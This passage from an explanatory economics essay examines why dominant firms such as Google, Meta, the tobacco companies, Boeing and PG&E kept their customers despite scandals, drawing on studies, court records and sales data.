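Users have complained for years that Google's results are getting worse. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tested this in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024) by repeatedly running 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones", from late 2022 to September 2023. They collected the top 20 results from Google (through a privacy service that passes on its results), Bing and DuckDuckGo, and compared them with results from a simple research search engine that has its own collection of web pages.

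They looked especially at affiliate links, which pay a website when a reader clicks through and buys something. A site that earns its income from these links has a reason to produce many shallow reviews designed to rank well.

| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | Research engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Spam sites among the most common sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

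Google had the least spam of the three commercial engines, although it had by far the most market power. Its updates removed many spam sites, but others gradually returned between updates. Over the year, affiliate spam fell somewhat in Google's results and more in Bing's. The variety of vocabulary on the pages, a rough sign of quality, fell on all three.

The pattern fits a contest with spammers better than a decision by a dominant firm to neglect its users. But the study does not rule out neglect by Google. It covered only one year of product searches, so it cannot show whether results were better in 2012, and it excluded the ads that Google itself places on the page.

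More ads do not always make a service worse. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analyzed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. Users' behavior suggested that they preferred the version with more prominent ads, perhaps because newer websites were more likely to advertise and the ads helped people find them. The result concerns the amount of advertising at one search engine, and users would presumably come to dislike the ads if an engine kept adding more.

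### Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram

In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. It banned an advertiser only if its systems put the chance of fraud at 95 percent or more. Suspected advertisers below that threshold could still advertise, but Meta charged them more.

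Meta told Reuters that the 10 percent figure was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a more accurate figure. It also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that the higher charges were meant to drive scammers away.

The documents are unusually direct evidence of how a company weighs such harm. For the first half of 2025, Meta told its advertiser-vetting team to avoid any action that would cost more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million, though Meta said this was not a hard limit. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Even if a $1 billion fine had been certain, it would have equaled only about seven weeks of that revenue. Meta later agreed to pay the states $18 billion over teenagers' mental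 health, which suggests that a company can badly underestimate its legal costs.

Users' complaints to Meta had little effect. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. Meta gave more weight to people whose departure could hurt it. A year earlier, it had told staff to focus on scams that impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these might upset advertisers and public figures.

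But the documents do not show that Meta's platforms had become more dangerous over time. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027. It tolerated other people's fraud because stopping it was expensive, and did not design the fraud to extract value from its users. This is closer to neglect than to the deliberate decline Doctorow describes.

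### What else could explain the decline?

Low interest rates may account for some of the early generosity. NPR's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) describes new platforms in Doctorow's first stage as having plenty of investors' cash. American interest rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to over 5 percent in 2023, which made future profit worth less to investors. In the software example, a firm that puts a weight of 0.9 on next year's profit will give up to $27 now to earn $30 later, but only $24 if the weight falls to 0.8. New customers then get a worse deal even if nobody has become more locked in. Interest rates cannot explain everything, since Facebook was making publishers pay to reach their own readers years before rates rose.

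A platform can also get worse and still be well worth using. In a 2019 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported that the median American they surveyed wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. The question was hypothetical, and it compared search with no search rather than with a better search engine. Such figures can mislead further for social media, because the student experiment on TikTok and Instagram found that some users would prefer that the platform did not exist.

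Some platforms did lose users. MySpace's members had friends there too, yet they left for Facebook. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and said the following July that it had lost about half its advertising revenue. Its rival Bluesky passed 20 million accounts in late 2024. Doctorow expects such departures because he thinks even the most locked-in users eventually reach a breaking point. But his theory is consistent with a declining platform either keeping or losing its users, so it is hard to refute unless it specifies when they will leave.

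The evidence best supports Doctorow's claim that a dominant platform can let its service get worse without losing many users. Mehta's findings support Doctorow's claim about business customers. Whether platforms have generally become worse for users, and in the order Doctorow describes, is much less certain. It is also hard to say how much each of the four restraints mattered, because he thinks they all weakened over roughly the same years.

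### Making it easier to leave

Doctorow wants laws that make leaving easier. Data portability lets customers take their records to a new supplier. Interoperability lets people on different services deal with one another, as customers of different phone companies can call each other. If $10 of the $30 switching cost in the software example comes from re-entering data and $20 from losing contact with other users, portability cuts the possible overcharge to $20, and adding interoperability cuts it to zero. Early discounts would shrink too, so customers gain most where those discounts were small or where the later harm would have exceeded them.

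Some of the best evidence comes from telephones. Until 1993, an American business that changed the supplier of its toll-free line lost its number. The economist Brian Viard found in a 2007 study that AT&T reduced its margins on toll-free services once the regulator let customers keep their numbers. Those customers could already receive calls from any network, whereas a person who leaves Facebook with a copy of their photos still leaves their friends behind. This may be why the right to such a copy, part of European law since 2018, has done little to reduce lock-in at Facebook.

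The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which large platforms have had to obey since March 2024, requires WhatsApp and Messenger to connect with rival messaging services that ask. WhatsApp announced its first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Both are too small to show how many people would leave WhatsApp if they could still message everyone on it. In the United States, Facebook sued Power Ventures in 2008 for letting people manage several social networks in one place, and won.

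In search, the obstacle to switching is users' lack of experience with Google's rivals rather than the rivals' lack of data. In September 2025, Judge Mehta barred Google from new exclusive deals and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser (Cases of Note, 2025). Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent and barely change market share. They estimated that asking new Chrome users to pick a search engine would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. In their simulations, making Bing the default everywhere and letting people choose only after they had used it for a while would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and leave users about as well off on average.

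## How did tobacco companies outlast the loss of their reputation?

American cigarette companies sold smokers a deadly product and lied to them about it. Smokers therefore had a clearer reason to feel harmed than Facebook's users, many of whom could reasonably feel that Cambridge Analytica had done them no harm. By the end of the 1990s, anyone could read the proof in the cigarette companies' own files, yet the companies remained very profitable.

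### What the public learned

In April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were quoting leaked documents from one of them, Brown & Williamson. Its top lawyer had written in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

States then sued the industry to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Minnesota's lawyers obtained a huge collection of internal industry documents, and the state's 1998 settlement put them online. Viscusi and Hersch (2010) note in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* that this made later lawsuits cheaper, because smokers' lawyers no longer had to gather the same evidence.

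The federal government brought its own case, United States v. Philip Morris, in 1999. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had violated racketeering law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. They had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld her main findings, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

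The companies did not have to pay damages. The government had cut its demand from $130 billion to $14.5 billion, most of it for a program to help smokers quit. Judge Kessler awarded none of it because an appeals court had limited her to preventing future violations. She banned labels such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *10 Appalling Tobacco Facts*.

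### Addiction as a switching cost

Withdrawal makes it hard for smokers to give up cigarettes, much as default settings, stored data and ties to friends make it hard for users to leave online platforms. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about half of American smokers try to quit each year, and fewer than one in ten succeed. According to Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Kessler found that the companies had controlled nicotine levels to create and sustain addiction.

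Addiction ties a smoker to nicotine rather than to a particular company. A Marlboro smoker who was disgusted with Philip Morris could switch to Camels, but their maker, R. J. Reynolds, was just as involved in the deception. The closest to an honest rival was Liggett, a small company that broke with the others in 1997. It admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and gave the states its documents.

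Smokers barely rewarded Liggett. Data collected by Viscusi and Hersch show that its share of US sales rose from 1.3 percent in 1997 to 2.2 percent in 2005. That gain may owe more to its low prices, since the later settlement with the states exempted part of its sales from payments. Philip Morris had 49 percent of the market in both 1998 and 2005.

### How smokers paid for the settlement

In November 1998, 46 states and the largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement. Together with earlier deals in the other four states, it committed the companies to pay about $250 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The agreement also banned billboards, cartoon characters and advertising aimed at young people.

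The annual settlement payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell after the settlement, not on how many they sold while they were deceiving people. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that all the state settlements together worked like a tax of 40 cents a pack, most of which the companies could pass on to smokers.

Tobacco companies could outlast the loss of their reputation because demand for cigarettes is inelastic, which means that sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Estimates of the price elasticity range from −0.4 to −0.7, so a 10 percent price increase cuts sales by 4 to 7 percent. An average pack cost $2.175 before the settlement. Adding 40 cents raises that price by 18.4 percent and cuts sales by 7 to 13 percent.

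Suppose a company sells 100 packs at the old price and makes 60 cents (an invented figure) on each, for a profit of $60. It then has to pay the states 40 cents a pack. The table shows its profit after price increases of different sizes, assuming its rivals match each increase.

| Price increase | Packs sold | Profit per pack | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $0.20 | $20 |
| 40 cents | 87–93 | $0.60 | $52–56 |
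| 60 cents | 81–89 | $0.80 | $65–71 |

If the company passes on only the settlement payment, it loses a little profit because it sells fewer packs. If it adds another 20 cents, it earns more than it did before. Smokers buy fewer packs but spend $224 to $247 on them, up from $217.50.

The companies could have raised prices this way before 1998, since total cigarette sales respond weakly to price, but a company that did so alone risked losing a large share of its sales to rivals. The settlement raised costs for all the big companies at once. It also pushed states to pass laws that charged new companies a similar amount per pack, even though they had taken no part in the deception. Without those laws, new companies could have undercut the ones that had settled.

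The major companies raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement*. That was nearly three times the cost of the settlements. They returned some of the increase through discounts, which kept smokers who might otherwise have quit or bought a cheaper brand. Spending on promotional allowances and price discounts rose from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005, after adjusting for inflation.

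High prices do leave the industry with fewer future customers. A study cited by Viscusi and Hersch estimated that the settlement reduced smoking by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20, but by only 5 percent among older adults, who had usually been addicted for longer.

### Lawsuits and the states' new interest

Before the settlement, the industry had never paid damages to an individual smoker. Afterward, juries heard about the companies' deception and began to award enormous sums. In 2002, a California jury awarded one smoker $28 billion in punitive damages. But judges reduced or overturned the largest awards, and a second jury cut the $28 billion to $13.8 million.

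The states had acquired a financial interest in the companies' survival. By 2005, states had raised $16 billion by selling bonds backed by their future settlement payments. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The appeal bond threatened the company's next payment to the states, and the value of the states' tobacco bonds fell by 20 percent. California canceled a planned bond sale. Attorneys general from many of the states that had sued Philip Morris now supported a smaller appeal bond. The judge reduced it, and the Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the verdict.

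The settlement payments gave state officials a reason to protect Philip Morris from a ruinous penalty. This protection was weaker than the implicit guarantee that a large bank enjoys, because no state had promised to rescue the company. The states also did little to shrink the business that was paying them. From 2000 to 2005, they spent only 3.5 percent of the settlement money on tobacco control.

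### Did investors punish tobacco companies?

A dollar invested at the end of 1925 in the company now called Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, would have grown to $2.65 million by the end of 2023. No other American stock did as well, according to research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Which U.S. Stocks Generated the Highest Long-Term Returns?* (2024). Much of that growth came after smoking had become disreputable. CNNMoney's *America's most successful stock* (2015) reports that a dollar put into the company in 1968 had grown to $6,638 by February 2015, compared with $87 for a dollar put into the S&P 500.

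High returns do not prove that investors ignored the companies' reputation. If many investors refuse to own a stock, its price falls, and those who buy it get the same dividends for less money. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $8 a share next year and increase it by 4 percent each year after that. Investors who want a 12 percent return will pay $100 a share, which is $8 / (0.12 − 0.04). If the only willing buyers want 14 percent, they will pay $80. The company then loses a fifth of its market value, while new buyers can expect to earn 14 percent a year instead of 12.

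Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, found that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks, known as "sin stocks", returned 0.26 percentage points a month more than stocks in similar industries such as food, soft drinks and hotels from 1965 to 2006, or about 3 points a year. Their valuations, relative to measures such as earnings, were 15 to 20 percent lower than those of comparable companies. Institutions such as pension funds, which must answer to the public, held fewer of their shares.

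From 1947 to 1965, as the public learned that smoking was dangerous, tobacco stocks lagged the market by about 3 percent a year. One would expect such a lag while investors were turning away from tobacco stocks, but they may also have been lowering their forecasts of cigarette sales.

Hong and Kacperczyk thought investors might also want a higher return for the risk of lawsuits. Tobacco companies may also have been lucky and lost less in court than investors had feared. But when Hong and Kacperczyk left tobacco out, the extra return fell only to 0.21 percentage points a month, so luck in the tobacco cases cannot explain most of it.

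A later explanation is that these companies are unusually profitable and invest little, and that stocks with those traits tend to do well in any industry. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) found that American sin stocks beat the market by 0.47 points a month from 1963 to 2016 after adjusting for market risk. The advantage became statistically indistinguishable from zero after also adjusting for profitability and investment. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* describes a study by Richey in which the same adjustment reduced the advantage from at least 2.5 percent a year to 0.1 percent.

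Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, made those adjustments too but still found a premium of 0.43 points a month from 1963 to 2018. The premium was larger from 2009 to 2018, but that period begins just after the 2008 crash. When they started the period in 2007, the premium was no longer statistically significant. They also counted a small casino company as heavily as Altria, while Blitz and Fabozzi weighted companies by market value. Blitz and Fabozzi's result is therefore the better guide to the biggest tobacco companies, and it suggests that investors punished them little, if at all.

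Even a 20 percent discount would put little pressure on a cigarette company. A low share price hurts a firm that needs to raise money by selling new shares, but cigarette companies generate more cash than they need. They often buy back their own shares, which a low price makes cheaper. They also cannot win back investors who object to tobacco without giving up their main business. Investors who stay away may earn less as a result. Norway's sovereign wealth fund calculated that excluding tobacco had reduced its total return by 1.2 percentage points over 11 years, according to The Evidence-Based Investor.

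### Why smoking fell anyway

About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, about 25 percent in 1997 and about 11 percent in 2023. Fewer young people started and more smokers quit as governments raised taxes, banned smoking in public places and publicized the health risks. Cigarette companies lost most of their potential customers, a far bigger loss than Facebook or Equifax suffered from any scandal.

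Most of the decline in smoking was probably not a reputational penalty. Someone who quits for fear of cancer is reacting to the product, and would have the same reason to quit if the manufacturer had been honest from the start. More than half of the decline also came before 1998, while most of the companies' internal documents were still secret. Smoking fell further after the documents were released, but prices were rising steeply at the same time. Between 1998 and 2008, 45 states raised their cigarette taxes, 20 of them by at least a dollar a pack.

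Reputation may have mattered most among people who had not started smoking, because they could reject cigarettes without going through withdrawal. The settlement paid for a national campaign called "truth", which told teenagers how the companies had manipulated their customers. Truth Initiative's *The Master Settlement Agreement* credits the campaign with saving $3 billion in health care and lost productivity from 2014 to 2019. Truth Initiative runs the campaign, so it has an interest in a high estimate, and the effect of the ads is hard to separate from that of higher prices.

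The industry's bad reputation probably also made taxes and smoking bans easier to pass, since few politicians wanted to defend companies that had lied about cancer. Nobody has measured this effect, and states had other reasons to raise taxes, including budget deficits.

A company can stay profitable for a long time while slowly losing customers. If sales fall by 4 percent a year and profit per pack rises by 6 percent, total profit grows by nearly 2 percent a year. Altria sold about 10 percent fewer cigarettes in 2024 than in 2023, but its operating profit from cigarettes and cigars stayed at around $11 billion.

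### New products and the Canadian settlement

Tobacco companies have also started selling other forms of nicotine as their customers switch to them. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, earned nearly 40 percent of its 2024 revenue from smoke-free products, mainly heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. A smoker who switches from cigarettes to one of these products may still be buying from the same company.

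The e-cigarette maker Juul was much less secure. Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of it in December 2018, when regulators and parents were already blaming Juul for a surge in teenage vaping. Juul's sales later collapsed, and Altria gave up its stake in 2023. Juul agreed to pay $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia in one of several settlements. Its users were addicted to nicotine too, but they could get it from dozens of other e-cigarette brands. Juul had also stopped selling most of its flavors, so the scandal was not the only reason users left.

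In March 2025, a Canadian court approved a C$32.5 billion settlement with the Canadian subsidiaries of three international tobacco companies. The subsidiaries had been under court protection from their creditors since 2019, after losing a case brought by smokers in Quebec, and had kept selling cigarettes throughout. Most of the money goes to the provinces and territories, with smaller amounts for smokers who became ill.

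The companies agreed to pay C$12.5 billion upfront and the rest out of future profits, which may take about 20 years. This takes more from their owners than the American settlement did, because the companies are less able to pass the cost on to smokers. A charge on each pack gives a company a reason to raise its price, but a charge on profit does not change which price is most profitable. However, the provinces will receive the full amount only if the companies keep making money from tobacco.

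## Did airlines punish Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes?

Airlines are better equipped to punish a supplier than smokers are. They spend months negotiating each purchase, lose money whenever a jet can't fly, and employ engineers who can judge an airplane. But an airline that wants a large jet has only two established suppliers, Boeing and its European rival Airbus.

### Two crashes and a door plug

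In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed shortly after takeoff in Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On both flights a single sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide until Boeing made the software less powerful and had it use two sensors (Fortune, 2025).

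Boeing had sold the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s could fly it without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per jet if regulators required such training. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, two of the company's technical pilots deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, and the FAA then set the training requirements using incomplete and inaccurate information. The deception helped Boeing keep its customers, because an airline that switched to Airbus would have had to retrain its pilots.

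In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair. Nobody died, but investigators found that the jet had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

### Why airlines could not simply leave

At the end of 2018 Airbus had 7,577 unfilled orders and was delivering 800 jets a year, a backlog of more than nine years. An airline that canceled a MAX would usually have had to join the back of that queue. Suppose an airline spends an extra $2 million a year on fuel and repairs for each old jet it keeps flying instead of a new one. If Airbus can deliver six years later than Boeing, switching costs the airline $12 million per jet, plus the cost of retraining pilots.

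Pilots normally qualify on one aircraft family at a time, and an airline's simulators, spare parts and mechanics' skills are also specific to that family. Southwest flew only 737s. An airline with a mixed fleet could switch more cheaply, but it still had to join the queue for other aircraft.

Airlines also pay deposits and installments years before delivery, and they can lose this money if they cancel without a contractual reason. Contracts commonly let a customer cancel without penalty once a jet is about a year late. The grounding therefore allowed many MAX customers to cancel without penalty in the spring of 2020, just as the pandemic left them with more jets than they needed.

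### Orders and deliveries

Net orders are new orders minus cancellations and changes to existing orders. A negative number means that Boeing lost more orders than it gained.

| | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of deliveries | Boeing net orders | Airbus net orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% | 893 | 747 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% | −87 | 768 |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% | −471 | 268 |
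| 2021 | 340 | 611 | 36% | 479 | 507 |
| 2022 | 480 | 661 | 42% | 774 | 820 |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% | 1,314 | 2,094 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% | 377 | 826 |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% | 1,173 | 889 |

Boeing won 31 percent of its and Airbus's combined net orders from 2019 through 2024, down from 54 percent in 2018. In 2020, customers canceled 655 Boeing orders, most of them for the MAX. Airbus, which faced the same pandemic, lost 115. The difference of 540 is a rough estimate of the cancellations the MAX crisis added, though it partly reflects that many MAX customers, unlike most Airbus customers, could cancel for free.

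Few airlines switched to Airbus outright. The clearest case was the Saudi airline flyadeal, which dropped a provisional order for up to 50 MAX jets in July 2019 and chose Airbus instead. Chinese state airlines ordered 292 Airbus jets in July 2022, but tension between the US and China gave them a separate reason to avoid Boeing.

Many of the customers with the most reason to be angry ordered from Boeing again. Ethiopian Airlines ordered 20 more MAX jets in 2023. Alaska Airlines ordered 105 in January 2026, two years after a door plug blew out of one of its MAX jets. Avolon, a leasing company, canceled 75 MAX orders in April 2020. In October 2026 it ordered 140, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026). Boeing had 165 new orders that month and no cancellations.

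By 2025 Boeing's share of net orders was 57 percent, slightly higher than before the crashes. Some of those orders came from countries negotiating trade deals with the United States, and airlines may have received bigger discounts than in 2018, so the figure may overstate Boeing's standing with airlines. Still, it shows little sign of a lasting loss of customers.

Deliveries have recovered more slowly. Boeing delivered 143 jets in the first quarter of 2026 and Airbus 114, but Airbus tends to deliver many of its jets late in the year. Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reported that Airbus needed a record 160 deliveries in December to reach its target of 870, which implies that it had delivered about 710 by the end of November. Boeing had delivered 524 by the end of October, according to Orient Aviation. If it delivered another 50 in November,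 its share of the two companies' deliveries for the first eleven months was about 45 percent.

### What the regulators did

Regulators caused most of the early fall in deliveries by grounding the MAX. Boeing's 737 deliveries fell from 580 in 2018 to 127 in 2019, which accounts for the whole drop in its deliveries that year. Boeing kept building the MAX for most of 2019 and parked hundreds of finished jets that airlines were not allowed to fly. American Airlines and Southwest kept flying theirs until the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. The FAA lifted its ban after 20 months.

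After the door plug blew out, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX jets a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency approved 47 in May 2026, and quotes Stephanie Pope, the head of Boeing's airliner business, as saying, "Demand is not our issue."

The cap held Boeing back less than one might expect, because production did not reach the limit of 38 jets a month until the middle of 2025. In 2024 Boeing delivered only about 22 737s a month, because it had slowed its assembly lines to fix quality problems and a strike then stopped them for seven weeks. Deliveries averaged about 40 a month in the first half of 2026 (based on figures from Boeing, 2026). Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47 a Month* reports that by that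 September a shortage of wings was slowing the move to 47.

The FAA's inspectors may have mattered more than its limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025) describes full-time inspectors at each major Boeing plant who could carry out audits and talk freely to staff. The FAA had also taken over the final safety check of each new MAX and 787 from Boeing's employees. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA gave that job back in July 2026, after an eight-month review.

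No airline could have done any of this alone. An airline can refuse to buy a jet, but it can't stop its competitors from flying the same model, and it may lose business to them if it grounds its own jets.

### What Boeing lost

Boeing earned $10.5 billion in 2018 and then lost about $36 billion over the next six years. In early 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, including about $8 billion in compensation to airlines. The pandemic, badly priced military contracts, defects in the 787 and the 2024 strike account for much of the rest. Boeing's shares fell from about $423 just before the second crash to about $217 at the end of 2025, while the S&P 500 rose about 150 percent.

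These losses are far heavier than those of Facebook or Equifax, but only part of them is a reputational penalty. Boeing lost money mainly because it could not build and deliver enough acceptable jets. According to Boeing, it had a record backlog of more than 6,300 airliners in October 2026. Yet its airliner business still lost $697 million in the third quarter, according to Airways Magazine's *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash*.

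Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, when the MAX was still grounded. In March 2024 the heads of several large American airlines asked to meet Boeing's directors without his successor, Dave Calhoun. Within days Calhoun announced that he would leave by the end of the year. The airlines used what Hirschman called voice, which means pressing a firm to change rather than leaving it. They could not easily leave Boeing, but they were too large for it to ignore. Investors and regulators were also losing patience with Calhoun, so the airlines were not solely responsible for his departure.

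Airlines spoke up mainly to protect their own interests. Before the Justice Department made its final deal with Boeing, it invited airlines that had bought the MAX to two of its meetings with the victims' families, but none attended either. The Polish airline LOT, however, had earlier asked the courts to recognize it as a victim of Boeing's crime.

The passengers who died were customers of the airlines, not of Boeing. Other travelers could avoid the MAX only by checking which model an airline planned to use, and airlines sometimes change aircraft at the last minute. Airlines therefore had less reason to punish Boeing than they would have had if travelers had refused to board the MAX.

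### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they promised to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with its terms. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, but 70 percent of that was compensation to airlines, and Boeing could deduct what it had already paid them. The crash victims' families received $500 million.

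The criminal fine was $243.6 million, equal to what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. By itself, a fine equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain to pay it. The cost of the grounding was a much bigger deterrent, but Boeing bore it only because the jets crashed. If the deception had come to light without any deaths, Boeing might have paid little more than the fine.

The door plug blew out two days before Boeing's three-year deal with the Justice Department was due to expire. FlightGlobal describes the blowout as the reason the department abandoned the deal, but in May 2024 the department formally found that Boeing had failed to build an adequate program to prevent fraud. For instance, workers had falsely stamped records to certify work on jets. JD Supra reports that Boeing received hundreds of internal reports about improper stamping and responded with training,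 but did not properly test whether the training worked, and the problem persisted. Five years after the crashes, neither the lost orders nor the threat of prosecution had fixed the problems in Boeing's factories.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) set out three years of probation, an independent monitor and a total fine of $487.2 million, with credit for the half Boeing had already paid. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to its process for choosing the monitor, which gave Boeing a veto and referred to diversity policies.

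In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed that May, prosecutors gave up on a conviction and promised to drop the charge. Boeing admitted the conspiracy and agreed to pay the second half of the fine, give the families another $444.5 million, and spend $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. It would hire a consultant of its choice in place of the monitor.

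O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the case in November 2025. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. Prosecutors had argued that they might lose at trial, which he called "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. But he concluded that a judge may not refuse a dismissal just because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest.

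Some of the families appealed. On March 31, 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that prosecutors had consulted the families properly and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

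### Was Boeing too important to convict?

Prosecutors did not cite Boeing's economic importance as a reason for leniency in any of the three agreements. In each one, they listed factors they had considered, such as the seriousness of the offense, Boeing's cooperation and the state of its compliance program, but did not mention jobs, airlines' need for jets or Boeing's role as a military supplier. O'Connor's summary of the prosecutors' reasons for dropping the case does not include these either.

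In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Consolidated Reply in Support of Its Rule 48(a) Motion to Dismiss* (2025), prosecutors argued that a trial might leave the families with no court-ordered compensation, while the agreement guaranteed it. They also said they lacked the evidence to charge Boeing with a crime related to the deaths. They no longer thought a monitor was necessary, because they had seen a year of progress under FAA supervision.

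Prosecutors may still have considered Boeing's importance. The lists in the agreements are not exhaustive, and the department's general guidelines allow prosecutors to weigh the harm a conviction would do to innocent employees, shareholders and the public. AP (2025) cited experts who thought a conviction could have jeopardized Boeing's status as a federal contractor.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the Justice Department was ready to make Boeing a felon in 2024, when the company was just as important. Experts quoted by The Spokesman-Review expected the government to keep buying from Boeing after a conviction because it depended on the company too much to stop. If they were right, prosecutors did not need to spare Boeing a conviction to keep it in business. Investors seemed unworried, since Boeing's shares rose about 0.5 percent on the first trading day after news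 of the plea deal, according to Legal Dive.

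## How did PG&amp;E survive its criminal convictions?

Boeing never stood trial, so nobody knows how much business it would have lost if convicted. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) has been convicted of six felonies over a gas explosion and has pleaded guilty to killing 84 people in a wildfire. It still delivers electricity, gas or both to about 16 million people in northern and central California.

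Households in most of that area cannot switch to another company's power lines. Many towns now buy electricity in bulk for their residents, and some homeowners have solar panels, but nearly all of them still depend on PG&E's grid.

Because PG&E has a monopoly, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets its rates, regardless of what customers think of the company. The CPUC adds up the costs it considers reasonable, such as wages and interest, and allows shareholders a return on the money they have put into equipment. Suppose PG&E spends $1 billion on new power lines, half of it borrowed and half from shareholders. If the CPUC allows a 10 percent return on the shareholders' half, customers pay $50 million in profit in the first year, on top of the cost of the lines and the interest. Routine maintenance earns no such return, and a company that spends less on it than the regulator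 budgeted can often keep the difference until the next review.

### San Bruno and the Camp Fire

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. According to ENR's *Guilty Verdict for PG&E in 2010 San Bruno Pipeline Blast*, the pipe had had a defective weld since 1956. In August 2016 a federal jury found PG&E guilty of five willful violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the investigation. By then the maximum fine was less than PG&E earned in a day. It was only $3 million, though prosecutors had originally sought $562 million, as KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported.

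The judge imposed the full fine and five years of probation, the longest possible term. *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the other terms, which included an outside monitor and 10,000 hours of community service. PG&E also had to spend up to $3 million on newspaper and television advertisements about its crimes. The advertisements might have hurt PG&E if its customers had been able to leave.

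On November 8, 2018, less than two years into PG&E's probation, a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower. The resulting Camp Fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in under an hour and a half. It destroyed about 18,800 buildings, according to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020). State investigators blamed years of inadequate inspections and found that PG&E had long failed to examine the tower up close despite signs of trouble (KQED's *State Probe Says PG&E Missed Deadly Flaw on Line*).

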